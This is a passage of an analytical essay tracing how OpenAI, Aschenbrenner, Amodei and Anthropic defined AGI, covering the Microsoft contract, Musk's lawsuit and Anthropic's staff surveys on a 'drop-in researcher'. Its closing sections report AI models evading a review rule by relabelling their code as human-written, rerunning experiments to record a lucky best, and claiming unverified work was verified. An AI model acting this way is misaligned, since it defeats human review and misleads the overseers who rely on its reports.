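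Microsoft and OpenAI avoided the problem of defining AGI in another part of the same agreement by setting limits on computing power, which engineers can measure without deciding whether a system is autonomous. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to these limits. OpenAI said the limits were well above the computing power developers used to train the leading models of the time.

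On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to make clear that their existing terms still applied. OpenAI (2026) wrote that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved remained the same. The statement refers back to the October announcement, which did not include a definition, so the public did not learn what the definition was.

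### Payments that no longer depend on AGI

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the companies capped the total, at $38 billion according to The Information. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but was no longer exclusive.

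The announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI term no longer applied, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* reports that the companies dropped it. The published terms mostly support this. AGI can no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity, because the exclusivity is already over, and the payments now have a final year and a maximum. But under the October terms, Microsoft's access to research methods could end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement does not say whether that provision survived.

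OpenAI and Microsoft eventually found a checkable trigger by using dates and a dollar limit. Like the old benchmark, the new limit is a sum that OpenAI has to earn or pay before an obligation ends. But the companies no longer call reaching it AGI, so OpenAI can pay the whole amount with earnings from a profitable assistant without raising the question of what AGI is. Microsoft's income apparently does not depend on the words "highly autonomous", though the Charter's pledge to assist a rival still does.

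### Musk's lawsuit and the claim about GPT-4

Musk had worried about the AGI term before he sued. In May 2023 he texted Altman and others that Microsoft might end up with "de facto control over AGI", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits. On February 29, 2024, he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court.

In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) claimed that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released in March 2023, was already AGI. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license, and to rule the same about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known mainly from a Reuters report.

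Musk cited GPT-4's exam results as evidence. The model scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and got 77 percent on a sommelier exam. Musk also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

Musk quoted OpenAI's definition in the complaint, including "highly autonomous", but his argument that GPT-4 was AGI addressed only the economic clause. He wrote that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which does not show that it was better at most of them. The Microsoft researchers' description of GPT-4 as an "incomplete" version of AGI also weakens his argument.

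The examination results don't measure autonomy, because an examiner sets the tasks. A practicing lawyer has to find out what the client's problem is, notice that a document is missing and remember to file the appeal on time. GPT-4, as OpenAI released it, answered when people wrote to it, much like system A, which needs a person to brief it and check every step. GPT-4 would have failed the autonomy clause even if it had outperformed everyone, including lawyers and sommeliers.

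Musk came closest to addressing autonomy when he discussed Q*. He noted that models like GPT-4 produce their output one piece at a time and cannot go back when they reach a dead end. He suggested that Q* might borrow a method from programs that search for routes through mazes, which would make it better at planning. He argued that this might make Q* an even clearer example of AGI, but he did not connect it with the words "highly autonomous".

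He also alleged that the board responsible for declaring AGI now consisted of people whom Altman had picked and Microsoft had approved, and who lacked the expertise to judge. Because Microsoft would lose its rights to anything the board called AGI, he argued, the board had "every reason to delay" and would keep putting off the declaration indefinitely. The incentive was real, and Nadella's later testimony about the board candidates gives the allegation some support. But a board could also have declined to call GPT-4 AGI in 2023 simply because it judged that the model didn't meet the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had no stake in the contract, later gave GPT-4 only 27 percent on their own scale of AGI.

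Another difficulty for Musk was that the promise he was suing over predated OpenAI's definition of AGI. He claimed that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, but the definition did not exist until 2018. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* conflates the promise with the later definition, saying that the founders set out in 2015 to create AGI as the Charter defines it. In the 2015 email that Musk quoted, Altman wrote only of creating "the first general AI". To decide whether GPT-4 fell under the founders' promise, a court would have had to work out what they meant by that phrase, and their meaning would not necessarily have included autonomy.

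OpenAI also defined AGI loosely in court. In its April 2025 counterclaims, filed after the dispute had moved to federal court, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out autonomy and paid work, and taken literally it would include a chess program. The phrase comes from the opening summary of a legal document, where lawyers tend to simplify, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had changed its definition.

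### What the court decided

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. By then the case was about other questions, none of which obviously required a definition of AGI. The jury had to consider whether Altman's and Brockman's messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, whether the two men had violated that trust by restructuring OpenAI, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

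On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach of trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury did not decide Microsoft's role.

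The court therefore did not rule on what AGI means or whether GPT-4 qualified. The lawsuit did add to the history of the definition by making the 2019 contract and the $92 billion figure public. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits". An appeal would first have to address the filing deadline, which a court can decide without interpreting "highly autonomous".

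## How OpenAI reworded AGI for the public, 2023 to 2025

In the years when its contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to profits, OpenAI described AGI to the public in several other ways, most of which left out autonomy. It did not announce any of them as a new definition. The Charter's wording, including "highly autonomous", was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

### "Generally smarter than humans"

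OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) came out on February 24, three months after the company released ChatGPT. It opens with the mission statement from the Charter, but explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording omits both the autonomy clause and the economic clause.

A system can be smart without being able to work alone. System A, which beats people at most paid work but needs somebody to brief it and check every step, could well count as "generally smarter than humans". So could a system that only answers questions. "Generally" may mean "in most subjects" or "on the whole", but neither meaning requires independence.

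Most of the post presents AGI as something that helps people. OpenAI imagined everyone having "help with almost any cognitive task" and wanted AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity", which recalls the "extension of individual human wills" in its 2015 launch announcement. In the section on long-term risks, though, OpenAI warned that an AGI might accelerate its own progress and that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do "grievous harm to the world". Both dangers are easier to imagine with a system that acts on its own, but OpenAI did not make autonomy part of the explanation.

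The post also mentions the Charter's pledge to assist other organizations instead of racing them. That pledge depends on what counts as AGI, and the Charter's definition includes a condition on autonomy that the post leaves out. OpenAI has kept both wordings since. In a March 2026 copy of its *About* page, "generally smarter than humans" appears just above a link to the Charter.

### Somebody you could hire

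In the fall of 2023, critics objected to the word "median" in a different description of AGI. Sam Altman had called AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. One Oxford researcher found the comparison "a bit offensive".

The description was already a year old by then. IBTimes UK traces it to the Lex Fridman Podcast, but it probably comes from an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of that interview, uses almost the same words to define AGI. Hoffman's firm, Greylock, dates the recording to August 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

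Altman said that such an AGI could do anything "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. He did not use the word "autonomous", but the comparison implies it, because nobody would be happy with a co-worker who needed instructions for every step. As in Nilsson's employment test, the AI may have as much help as a person in the same job would get. It therefore needs autonomy of execution and as much autonomy of planning as the job involves, which is a lot for someone teaching themselves medicine. A co-worker pursues the employer's aims, so the comparison does not suggest autonomy of ends.

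In other respects, Altman required less of AGI than the Charter does. His AGI has to match a median person rather than outperform people, and it works only at a computer, much like the "drop-in remote worker" of later discussions. Elsewhere in the interview, which Greylock published as Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*, Altman described agents that use a computer on someone's behalf. The user says what they want, refines it in conversation, and "the computer just does it for you". Such an agent carries out the task autonomously but consults the user a fair amount.

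Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a definition closer to the Charter's. According to The Decoder, she defined AGI as a system that can generalize and take over human work in many areas. "Take over" suggests that the work no longer requires the person who used to do it, though "many areas" is a weaker requirement than the Charter's "most" work.

Altman criticized his own definition of AGI in an April 2024 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). When the interviewer reminded him that he had once defined AGI as software with the competence of a median human at tasks, Altman called that "too loose of a definition" and said that a forecast would need a more precise one. The interviewer's paraphrase left out the reference to a co-worker, which had implied autonomy, and Altman did not restore it. He thought that people who ask about AGI mostly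 want to know when the economy and their own lives will change. He could imagine AI that had PhD-level intelligence in every field, and perhaps did "some autonomous research," but had no visible effect on economic growth for years.

### Five stages, with agents in the middle

OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of progress toward AGI on July 9, 2024, and planned to share it with investors, according to PYMNTS. Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document with the scale, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the document's descriptions of the levels. OpenAI did not grade the levels by autonomy, so the last column below is an inference from the wording.

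| Stage | Description | Autonomy it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | None beyond answering |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | None beyond solving the problem given |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Execution, and some planning |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | None by itself, since a tool can "aid" |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Planning, over a long period |

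OpenAI thought it was at the first stage and close to the second. PYMNTS adds that agents, the third stage, can spend several days acting for a user. An agent that spends three days arranging a conference has to carry out many steps without direction and choose some of them itself, but the user sets the aim.

The Charter requires autonomy and economic performance together, in whichever order they are achieved. The scale instead puts autonomy at its middle stage, two below the top, and its description of agents does not compare them with people. System C, which works entirely alone but beats people at only 30 of 100 kinds of work, could be an agent in this sense. An agent that regularly booked the conference in the wrong city would still be a system "that can take actions". A laboratory could therefore announce that its AI had become autonomous long before the AI outperformed anyone.

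The scale fits how Greg Brockman described progress to Congress in June 2018, when he placed systems that devise and run their own chemistry experiments between the AI of the day and AGI. It made that idea an official sequence. It also leaves room for much more autonomy after the agent stage, since the last stage resembles the company that Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to in 2019.

The stages might not come in this order. An AI could help invent a drug by suggesting molecules to chemists who run every experiment themselves, which would make it an innovator without ever having been an agent. It is also unclear where on the scale AGI begins, since AGI was missing from it, as Goldman (2024) noticed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. AGI needs hardly any autonomy if it begins with reasoners, but more than many people would read into "highly autonomous" if it begins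 with organizations.

Altman saw the lack of a line marking where AGI begins as an advantage. In November 2024 he said that asking whether a system is AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer". In a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025 and quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said of the five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". People who apply the term to the first level, chatbots, do not think that AGI has to be autonomous.

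### Agents at work before AGI

On January 5, 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not say how OpenAI had traditionally understood it, and journalists supplied different definitions. TIME quoted the Charter's definition, but VentureBeat (2025) wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and did not mention that autonomy had been part of the definition.

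Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'*, judged that Altman more likely meant the Charter's definition than the profit benchmark. One clue was the next sentence of the post, in which Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Altman's word "traditionally" also points to the oldest definition. But he did not claim that the agents would be AGI. Two weeks later he denied rumors of a secret breakthrough, writing that OpenAI was not about to release AGI, "nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). Agents would thus have jobs before AGI existed, which matches the order of the five stages if AGI comes somewhere after the third.

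Altman's next essay, *Three Observations* (February 2025), calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and then defines it as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". A problem is narrower than a job, because someone has usually identified and described it before the system receives it. A program that solved such problems one at a time, with a person choosing each one, would satisfy this definition.

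The essay discusses autonomy separately, in a passage on agents that will "eventually feel like virtual co-workers". Altman's example is a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. Unlike the co-worker of 2022, whom an employer would be happy with, this agent would be a junior who needs "lots of human supervision and direction". Altman thought it would matter anyway, because a company could have a million of them. They would still be closer to system A than to anything "highly autonomous", because they would all need supervision.

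Altman also called AGI "just another tool" in one sense, and "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". In the lever comparison, people set the goals, and Altman expected those who are good at deciding what to do to become more valuable.

In the essay's footnote about the contract, Altman wrote that he used the term AGI to try to communicate clearly, and that "we do not intend to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" governing the relationship with Microsoft. He evidently knew that his wording differed from a definition with legal consequences.

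### "Not a super useful term"

At a conference in June 2025, Altman said that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", and that even the same person will often define it differently (AI Magazine, 2025). In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, CNBC asked him whether the model brought AGI any closer. He replied, "I think it's not a super useful term" (CNBC article reposted by Newsio, 2025).

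His reason was that different companies and people define AGI differently. He gave the example of AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", and objected that the nature of work keeps changing. This definition resembles the Charter's economic clause, but has "a significant amount" in place of the stronger "most" and doesn't mention autonomy. His objection applies equally to the Charter, which doesn't specify which year's economy counts. But it is no reason to drop the autonomy clause, because one can ask whether a system needs supervision in any economy.

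Altman also said that GPT-5 did not meet his own definition of AGI because it could not keep learning on its own. The Charter does not require this, but continuous learning is close to a precondition for planning autonomously over long periods. It does not guarantee autonomy, since a system could learn continuously and still ask permission for everything it does.

That October, at OpenAI's developer conference, Altman again called AGI a fuzzy concept and said he had several definitions of it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports that he thought AI could not yet run a multibillion-dollar company autonomously, and that the first billion-dollar company run entirely by agents, which would be the top of the five-stage scale, was probably years away.

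### A looser standard or plainer words

OpenAI may have changed its wording because it was loosening its standard as its products came closer to meeting it. It may instead have been using plain words for general readers while the Charter stayed in force.

| Date | Wording | How much | How well | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Stated |
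| August 2022 | Altman's co-worker | What a remote co-worker does at a computer | As well as a median person | Implied |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Unspecified | Smarter than people | Absent |
| July 2024 | Five-stage scale | Up to the work of an organization | Varies by stage | A stage on the way |
| February 2025 | *Three Observations* | Problems in many fields | At human level | Absent |
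| August 2025 | Altman's example on CNBC | A significant amount of the world's work | Unspecified | Absent |

The differences between the first and fifth rows make a good case that OpenAI loosened its definition. "Most" became "many", "outperform" became "human level", and the autonomy clause disappeared. The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* accused Altman of loosening the definition in December 2024, after he guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". OpenAI had written in 2023 that AGI would bring a serious risk of "drastic accidents, and societal disruption", so an AGI that hardly matters seems to be a lesser technology than the one it described then. Altman later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" without much effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have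 already "whooshed by"*.

The dates are a problem for this explanation. Altman compared AGI with a median person before ChatGPT existed, and six months later the phrase "smarter than humans" set a higher bar. Brockman and Sutskever had already replaced "autonomous" with "automated" in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing close to AGI to sell. GPT-5 could arguably tackle complex problems at human level in many fields, so Altman could have set the bar low enough for it to count as AGI. Instead, in August 2025, he held it to a requirement that his February essay had not mentioned.

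The documents better support the plain-words explanation. The footnote in *Three Observations* almost explicitly separates clear communication from binding definitions, though it covers only the Microsoft contract, not the Charter. OpenAI also kept the strict wording where a decision depended on it, even in the same year that it used a different wording for general readers. Nine months after *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Fanatical Futurist (2023) quoted OpenAI's account of how its board would determine when it had attained AGI, which again defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

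OpenAI could have kept autonomy in the definition and still used plain language. "AI that can do most jobs better than people, without supervision" is as easy to understand as OpenAI's 2023 wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The desire for simplicity explains why OpenAI dropped "economically valuable" much better than it explains why it dropped "highly autonomous". OpenAI may have thought autonomy unimportant in 2023, or it may not have wanted to alarm people in a post that presents AGI as an amplifier of humanity.

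Altman's remark that AGI is not a useful term may have had another motive. In a comment to Fortune that Enlightened Spectator quotes, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation" while building ever more powerful models. He may be right, but other prominent people were also backing away from AGI talk that summer. Fortune included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had no OpenAI product to defend, in what it called a "wholesale vibe shift toward pragmatism" in the industry.

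On balance, the plain-words explanation fits OpenAI's official texts better, since neither the Charter nor the "generally smarter" wording changed once published. Altman's own descriptions became vaguer about how much AGI must do and how well. But the company's general-audience wording omitted autonomy from the start, in February 2023, rather than dropping it gradually.

Drafts of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, or emails about it, could help explain why OpenAI changed the wording. They might show that a writer objected to "highly autonomous" as jargon, or worried that no chatbot would ever meet that standard. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made similar drafts of the Charter public.

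OpenAI's conduct would be stronger evidence than its drafts. If the plain-words explanation is right, OpenAI would apply the Charter's definition to its own systems and to other people's whenever something important depended on the answer. If OpenAI declined to assist a rival that was about to finish a system, on the ground that the system was not "highly autonomous", and then called an equally supervised system of its own AGI, it would have loosened the standard for itself.

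## AGI described as a drop-in remote worker, 2024 to 2026

Less than two years after Altman compared AGI with a co-worker, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the idea a catchier name, the "drop-in remote worker." Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024, in his telling because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document. He then started an investment fund for AGI and published a 165-page essay alongside it.

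In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected chatbots to develop into agents more like "drop-in remote worker replacements" than tools. In engineering, a drop-in replacement is a part that can replace the old one without changes to the rest of the machine. Similarly, a drop-in remote worker is an AI system that an employer can assign a job as they would a remote employee, without redesigning the work around it. His investment fund gave Aschenbrenner a stake in the forecast, but not obviously in this way of describing AGI.

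### What a chatbot lacks

Aschenbrenner thought that the chatbots of 2024 were already clever enough for much office work, but that a few missing abilities kept people from using them for it. He called adding those abilities "unhobbling".

Chatbots lacked the ability to learn the context of a job. A chatbot is like a bright new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's files or met anyone there. Aschenbrenner proposed letting the system read all those files, as a new employee does over the first few weeks. The system also needed to use a computer as office workers do, with email, spreadsheets and calls, rather than only exchange text with one person.

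The ability that matters most for autonomy was working for weeks. Aschenbrenner measured this in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of thought comes to

100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens.

The chatbots of the time could use a few hundred tokens on a question before they became incoherent, which is very roughly equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Work that lasts several weeks requires more than producing longer text. A worker has to make a plan, notice when part of it has failed and try something else.

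A system with all these abilities would have autonomy of execution. It would also need some autonomy of planning, because an instruction such as "move our customer records to the new database by August" leaves the intermediate goals to whoever does the work.

Aschenbrenner also argued that firms would adopt a drop-in worker more easily than a tool. An accounting firm that buys a tool has to decide which steps to use it for, connect it to other software and teach its staff when to trust it. But the firm already knows how to set up an email account for a new accountant, introduce them to colleagues and assign them clients. He therefore thought many firms might still be struggling to fit in earlier tools when the drop-in worker arrived, and that the economic effects could then come suddenly.

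The job that mattered most to Aschenbrenner was AI research. He wrote that by 2027 AI might well do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and would look "more like an agent, like a coworker", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* explains that his argument for very fast progress requires automating only AI research. With a few more years of growth in computing power, a laboratory might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers.

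### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar description in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) quotes at length. He dislikes the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He described this as a system that can do anything a person working virtually can do through text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and do it better than the most capable people in the world. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

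The property closest to the Charter's autonomy clause is the ability to do long tasks. Besides answering questions, powerful AI can do assigned work that takes hours, days or weeks "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needs to. Like Morris and colleagues' fully autonomous agent, it can consult people when necessary and still count as autonomous.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, uses the same description, word for word, for the level of AI that raises concerns for civilization as a whole. His earlier essay was mostly about benefits, so he evidently thinks the same ability to work alone for weeks makes such a system both valuable and dangerous.

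### The Charter's definition, part by part

| | The Charter | Drop-in remote worker | "Powerful AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | "Highly autonomous" | That of an employee with a manager | Works for hours, days or weeks, and asks when necessary |
| Range of work | Most economically valuable work | Jobs that people can do remotely | What a person can do through a computer |
| Quality | Outperforms humans | Good enough to take an employee's place | Better than the most capable people |
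| Whose aims | Not stated | The employer's | Those of whoever assigns the task |

OpenAI did not define "highly" in "highly autonomous", but comparing the system with an employee gives a standard that an employer can measure. As in Nilsson's employment test, the system may have as much help as a person in the same job would get. If a payroll clerk takes up three hours of a manager's time each week after two months in the job, a system that takes up three hours or less is independent enough for that job. System A, which needs constant checking, would take up the manager's whole week.

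The drawback is that the standard depends on the job. A finance director may answer to a board that meets four times a year, so that job can require more autonomy than a junior clerk's, with a supervisor in the next room. A company could announce a drop-in remote worker by picking a closely supervised job, for which its system would need little autonomy of planning. The phrase also does not specify how many jobs the system must be able to do. System C, which works entirely alone but beats people at only 30 of 100 kinds of work, could be a drop-in worker in any of those 30 that people do remotely. Aschenbrenner meant a system for remote jobs in general, but that breadth comes from his forecast, not from the phrase.

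A drop-in worker limited to remote jobs can fall below the Charter's threshold. Suppose people can do 40 of the 100 kinds of paid work remotely. A system that outperforms them at all 40 still falls short of the 51 that the economic clause requires. It might pass if one counted wages instead of kinds of work, but neither count measures its autonomy.

Requiring a system to replace workers rather than outperform them can make the definition easier or harder to satisfy. A system that does a job equally well for a tenth of the salary can replace an employee without outperforming anyone on quality, which makes the definition easier to satisfy. But a system can also be faster and more accurate at every task on a list and still be unable to hold the job, so the definition can be harder to satisfy too. Amodei avoids making it easier in this way by keeping a standard of quality higher than the Charter's.

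Shorter versions of these descriptions tend to leave out the system's independence. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critique of Aschenbrenner's essay, restates his idea of AGI as technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work as well as people or better. Only the word "automate" suggests that the system works for weeks without a person.

### Autonomous under instruction

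An employee chooses the means but not the ultimate aim. Both the drop-in worker and Amodei's "smart employee" have this kind of autonomy. The comparison to an employee would make no sense if "autonomous" meant setting one's own ultimate aims, because an employee who did that at work would soon be fired.

The Charter's definition leaves that reading open, and only its other passages, which describe AGI as something people use, make it unlikely. The 2024 wording rules it out in the definition itself, because an employer assigns the job and, in Amodei's version, somebody "gives" the system its tasks. His system may take directions from people or give them, so it could manage a human team, but a manager also works toward aims that someone higher up has set.

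Reaching AGI in the sense of a drop-in remote worker does not require building a system with aims of its own, but the description does not exclude such a system either. Many people do their jobs well while caring mainly about something else. An AI that had somehow acquired its own aims could likewise do everything its employer asked for months and pass as a drop-in worker.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both compare AI to an employee who judges how to carry out a task, but neither includes a real employee's ability to refuse orders, report crimes or resign. This makes their worker more like the tool in OpenAI's early phrase, "an extension of individual human wills", than it first appears.

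### Whether firms have slots to drop a worker into

*AGI is not a milestone*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices and reconciles accounts, but also knows that one supplier always bills twice in December and whom to call about it. A program might do every task in the job description and still not fully replace the bookkeeper.

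This is a good objection to inferring from test scores that AI can replace workers, but a weaker one to the definition, because Aschenbrenner counts learning the context of a job among the missing abilities. A system that never found out about the December invoices would not yet be a drop-in worker. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, has the same limitation, because a client has already separated each project from the surrounding job.

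The question of responsibility is harder to answer. An employer can discipline an accountant, and a court can hold one liable for false accounts. If no AI can sign the accounts, a manager has to sign instead, and a careful manager will check them more thoroughly than if an accountant had already signed. The AI would then work with less autonomy than the person it replaced, however capable it was.

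Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the spread of AI depends on organizations, which change slowly. Aschenbrenner would reply that the drop-in worker avoids this problem because organizations don't have to change to use it. But Anthropic, which has better access to its models than any customer and strong reasons to use them, has redesigned part of its own work around them. In June 2026 it described a case in which Claude Mythos 5 was helping an engineer add code. Because an AI agent had written the code, two people had to approve it, instead of the one required for human-written code. The model tried to relabel the code as the engineer's work, which shows why the stricter rule was needed, but a permission check stopped it.

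Firms may also prefer to redesign work completely rather than fit a drop-in worker into existing jobs. The drop-in worker is comparable to the single large electric motor that many factory owners first installed in place of a steam engine, keeping the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains in productivity came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

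Suppose an insurance office has 20 people who each decide 10 claims a day from start to finish. The owner buys a program that drafts all 200 decisions, and keeps 4 people to check 50 each. Sixteen jobs disappear, even though the program could not have done any of them alone, since somebody has to check everything it produces. If most of the economy changed in this way, supervised programs might satisfy the Charter's economic clause before anyone had built a drop-in worker.

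The drop-in worker is a poor measure of how much AI has changed the economy, even if, as a defender of the phrase can argue, substitution comes first because it is easy and redesign follows once a firm has learned what the system can do. The phrase works better as a test of autonomy, since the insurance program fails it for lack of independence. Drexler's argument for services implies a risk in making the drop-in worker a goal for laboratories, because a laboratory that sets out to build an artificial employee may build in more independence than the insurance office needed.

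### Anthropic asks its staff

In February 2026, Anthropic used the idea of a drop-in worker to help decide how to release a model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it can "fully automate the work" of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have to show that it had dealt with the risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals.

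Automated tests could no longer settle the matter, because Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes one test that involved making a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours, and the model reached 427-fold with experimental supporting software.

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better tools and supporting software would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of those last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either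 had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as zero out of 16.

METR criticized this result in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It reported that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short, so the accurate count was 15, with one person not answering. The most pessimistic answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent. If all 15 had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the published result would have been the same. Anthropic had also told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

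METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests. It recommended a larger sample, which was feasible because Anthropic had earlier surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for deciding no longer worked.

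The staff's comments are better evidence than their votes. Staff said the model persistently fell short in managing a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and in understanding the organization's priorities when it had to make trade-offs. Both belong to autonomy of planning. Staff also found that the model struggled to change a plan when it received new information and lost track of context in large codebases. It could read up to a million tokens at once, about four weeks of thought at Aschenbrenner's rate, so being able to read the company's files is evidently not enough to know the job.

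Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the work. With some human handholding, it sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in less than a day. This is a real example of system A, at least for one job, because a person using the program far outperformed an employee, but the program could not replace the employee. The median respondent estimated that using the model had doubled their productivity, as one would hope from an excellent tool.

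METR pointed out that full replacement may be the wrong thing to watch for, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments, engineering and analysis while people only chose the direction of the research. Autonomous execution would then be enough to create the danger, and a survey about drop-in researchers would not detect it.

### What Anthropic reported later in 2026

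Anthropic repeated the survey in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, this time asking 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of becoming one after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic did not follow up with them, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers again.

Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people gave a hopeful answer about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 did about its stronger successor. The samples are tiny and may have included different people, but a measure that barely changes when the model improves is not much use as a warning. Anthropic described the second result as consistent with the model not being a drop-in researcher. Zvi replied, correctly as a point of logic, that it was just as consistent with the model being one.

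By then Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under the new version of its policy, a model reaches it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Replacing the whole research staff includes replacing the people who decide what to study, which requires far more autonomous planning than an entry-level job. The second condition can be met without replacing anyone, which partly addresses METR's point about research that people still direct.

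The change makes the later reports harder to compare with the first survey. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was not close to substituting for its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones", which left open whether the model could fill one junior post.

Its examples of failures are more helpful. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. Nobody directed those steps, so the model was clearly able to act autonomously, but it lacked the judgment to see that the work was pointless or the honesty to leave the result alone.

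The June report on Mythos 5 has the same pattern. Anthropic looked through 886 everyday uses of the model and found 41 in which it stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. In one of these, the model told a user that a rebuilt revenue report had been "verified end-to-end", but it failed as soon as the user ran it. Together, these failures make up about 6 percent of the uses, and a manager who cannot tell which 6 percent has to check everything. Anthropic judged that AI was speeding up its engineering more than its research judgment. METR, which tested the model before release, thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

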